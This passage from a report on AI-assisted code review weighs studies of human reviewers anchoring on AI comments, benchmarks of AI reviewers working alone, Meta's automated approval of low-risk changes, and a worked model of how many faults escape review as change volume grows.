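ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those comments added very little of their own, reporting a median of 50% of the problems, the same as developers with no help. If they had found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, just as developers working alone found half of all the problems, their total would have been about 71%.

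Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines across all their reviews, while those who started from ChatGPT's comments covered only 371, mostly in places where ChatGPT had already commented. The ChatGPT group reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were minor. They also saved no time, because they had to check each of ChatGPT's comments against the code.

When developers were given the complete set of comments, they kept almost all of them and so reported nearly all the planted problems. A better tool would therefore raise the number of problems reported, and today's tools are much better than GPT-4. Code where the tool has found nothing should still worry a company, because developers stopped looking there. The study was small, with 24 reviews for each condition, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a current model.

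Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the person has finished reviewing. Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same public projects. An AI had also reviewed about four in five of the agent-written pull requests that a person reviewed, but the records don't show whether the AI or the person reviewed first, or whether the person read the AI's comments.

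*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers tried two tools, one that presented its review at the start and one that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial doesn't establish which tool helped them find more faults.

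AI review may not relieve overloaded reviewers either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that those who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up. This fits the experiment, which found no time savings, but another possible explanation is that the busiest teams adopt these tools first.

### AI reviewers on their own

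*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of AI reviewers working alone. The test used 1,000 bugs from public projects and 800 from two of a large company's private repositories. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave that pull request to an AI reviewer, which could search the project and run code. They didn't tell the reviewer that the pull request contained a bug.

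On the public projects, the best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, did so 47.7% of the time. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

Human reviewers had caught half of the public bugs before the merge, and the other half came to light afterwards. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second. The second figure matters more for a company that already has human reviewers, because it covers bugs that the original review missed.

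Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and AI together would catch 82.1%. The 50% results from how the researchers built the set, so it doesn't measure people at work. The 82.1% doesn't either, because it adds the AI's finds to everything that people had caught without it. This assumes that people would look just as hard with the AI's comments in front of them, which Tufano and colleagues' developers didn't do.

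The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. This hurt them on the company's private code, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. Public code may also have been in the models' training data, which would have made those bugs easier to find.

These results measure how many known bugs an AI reviewer finds, not how often it raises false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and at most a few could be about the one known bug. The rest may have been other real problems, trivial points or mistakes.

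*CR-Bench* and its successor measured both how many bugs AI reviewers found and how many of their comments were useful. According to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best AI reviewers caught only about a third of known bugs. 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs. A tool that comments only when it is sure will look very good to a developer who judges it by its comments, even if it misses most bugs.

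The gap between a third and 72% is large, but the tests used different bugs and models. The reviewers in Yang and colleagues' test could also run code and use other tools, while those in *CR-Bench-v2* couldn't, except possibly Gemini Code Assist, whose workings aren't public. The earlier *CR-Bench* (2026) found that making a model reconsider its own review turned up more bugs but also more noise. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the same idea improved both the share of bugs found and the usefulness of the comments, so the trade-off may not be permanent.

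*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports very small experiments which suggest that AI reviewers find textbook bugs more dependably than bugs that only someone who knows the particular business would recognize. Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. Detection of the business-specific bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Each experiment used just five short functions, so the range is more informative than an average.

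Meta has tried removing the human reviewer from selected changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that developers later reversed the automatically approved changes a third as often as other changes, and that these changes led to incidents one-fiftieth as often. Meta automates only changes it has already judged low-risk, so the results suggest that it selects them well. They can't show that the AI reviews better than a person, because people reviewed the harder changes.

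### How many faults escape

The number of faults that get past review depends on three things:

faults that escape = changes × share with a serious fault × share of those that reviewers miss

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week, 3% of them have a serious fault when they reach review, and reviewers catch 60% of those faults. Each week, 12 of the 30 faults escape. If agents triple the number of changes and hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the faults, 54 of 90 escape.

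| Scenario | Serious faults | Caught | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, people catch 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 3,000 changes, people catch 60% | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| 3,000 changes, people catch 50%, the median in Tufano and colleagues' experiment | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 3,000 changes, people catch 40% | 90 | 36 | 54 |
| 3,000 changes, an AI reviewer alone catches 72% | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| 3,000 changes, people catch 40% and an AI reviewer then catches 64% of the rest | 90 | 71 | 19 |

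Here, the increase in volume lets more faults through than carelessness does. Even if reviewers caught the same share of faults as before, three times as many would escape. To keep the number that escape at 12, reviewers would have to catch 87% of the faults, well above the rate in any of the experiments on unaided reviewers.

Evidence supports some of the assumed numbers. A tripling is realistic because Bodkin and colleagues found that the typical regular contributor to AI projects was submitting nearly three times as much code. The 50% comes from an experiment, though most of the problems planted in it made the code harder to maintain rather than changing what the program did. The 72% and 64% come from the public projects Yang and colleagues studied, and a company should expect lower figures on its own code.

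The other two figures, the 3% and the fall from 60% to 40%, are guesses, because nobody has measured them. METR's results can't replace the 3%, because maintainers reject many changes that have no serious fault. The experiments show that people do worse on larger and more complex changes, but none gave the same reviewers three times as much work.

The two rows with an AI reviewer look best, but they leave out the time needed to read its comments. At six comments a change, a reviewer like Opus 5 would produce 18,000 comments a week on 3,000 changes, to catch at most 90 serious faults. Reading them at one minute each would take 300 hours. Every change in the test contained a bug, so the reviewer might comment less on changes with nothing wrong. The company could also read only the first comment on each change, but Opus 5's first comment named the bug less than half the time.

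### From the laboratory to a familiar codebase

In most of these experiments, participants read strangers' code, often chosen so that nobody would need background knowledge. They lacked a reviewer's main advantage, which is familiarity with the system. A reviewer who has worked on a booking system for years may know that a certain field is sometimes empty, or that another program depends on an old name. That kind of knowledge could matter a great deal, since most of the company bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection weren't visible in the changed lines.

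Other differences make faults easier to find in the laboratory. Participants know that researchers are watching, have only a few short pieces of code to read, and aren't trying to finish their own work. It isn't clear which set of differences has the larger effect, so the 50% figure could be too low or too high for reviewers at work. METR's study comes closest to normal conditions because its reviewers maintained the projects whose code they reviewed. They still rejected a third of the human-written changes that those projects had accepted.

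None of these experiments tested action approval. The nearest evidence is still Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands.

Both the experiments and the records of public projects suggest that reviewers seem to treat code much the same when they know AI wrote it. Within the same project, people review agents' pull requests about as often as each other's. This conflicts with surveys, in which developers say they are stricter with AI-written code.

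METR's maintainers had to decide on a first attempt. In public projects, agents' pull requests could go through several rounds of revision, and a person may have checked the code before submitting it. These differences may explain why METR's results seem to clash with the high share of agents' pull requests that public projects merge, which was 77% in one collection of Python projects.

The number of comments reviewers leave may be a poor guide to how many faults they miss. Bodkin and colleagues found far fewer human comments per line of code than in early 2024, which fits the finding that reviewers look less closely at larger changes. That drop doesn't necessarily mean reviewers are missing more faults, because Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers may comment most on the riskiest files, or many of their comments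 may have little to do with bugs. A company that wants to know how many faults its reviewers miss would learn more by planting a few in test changes than by counting comments.
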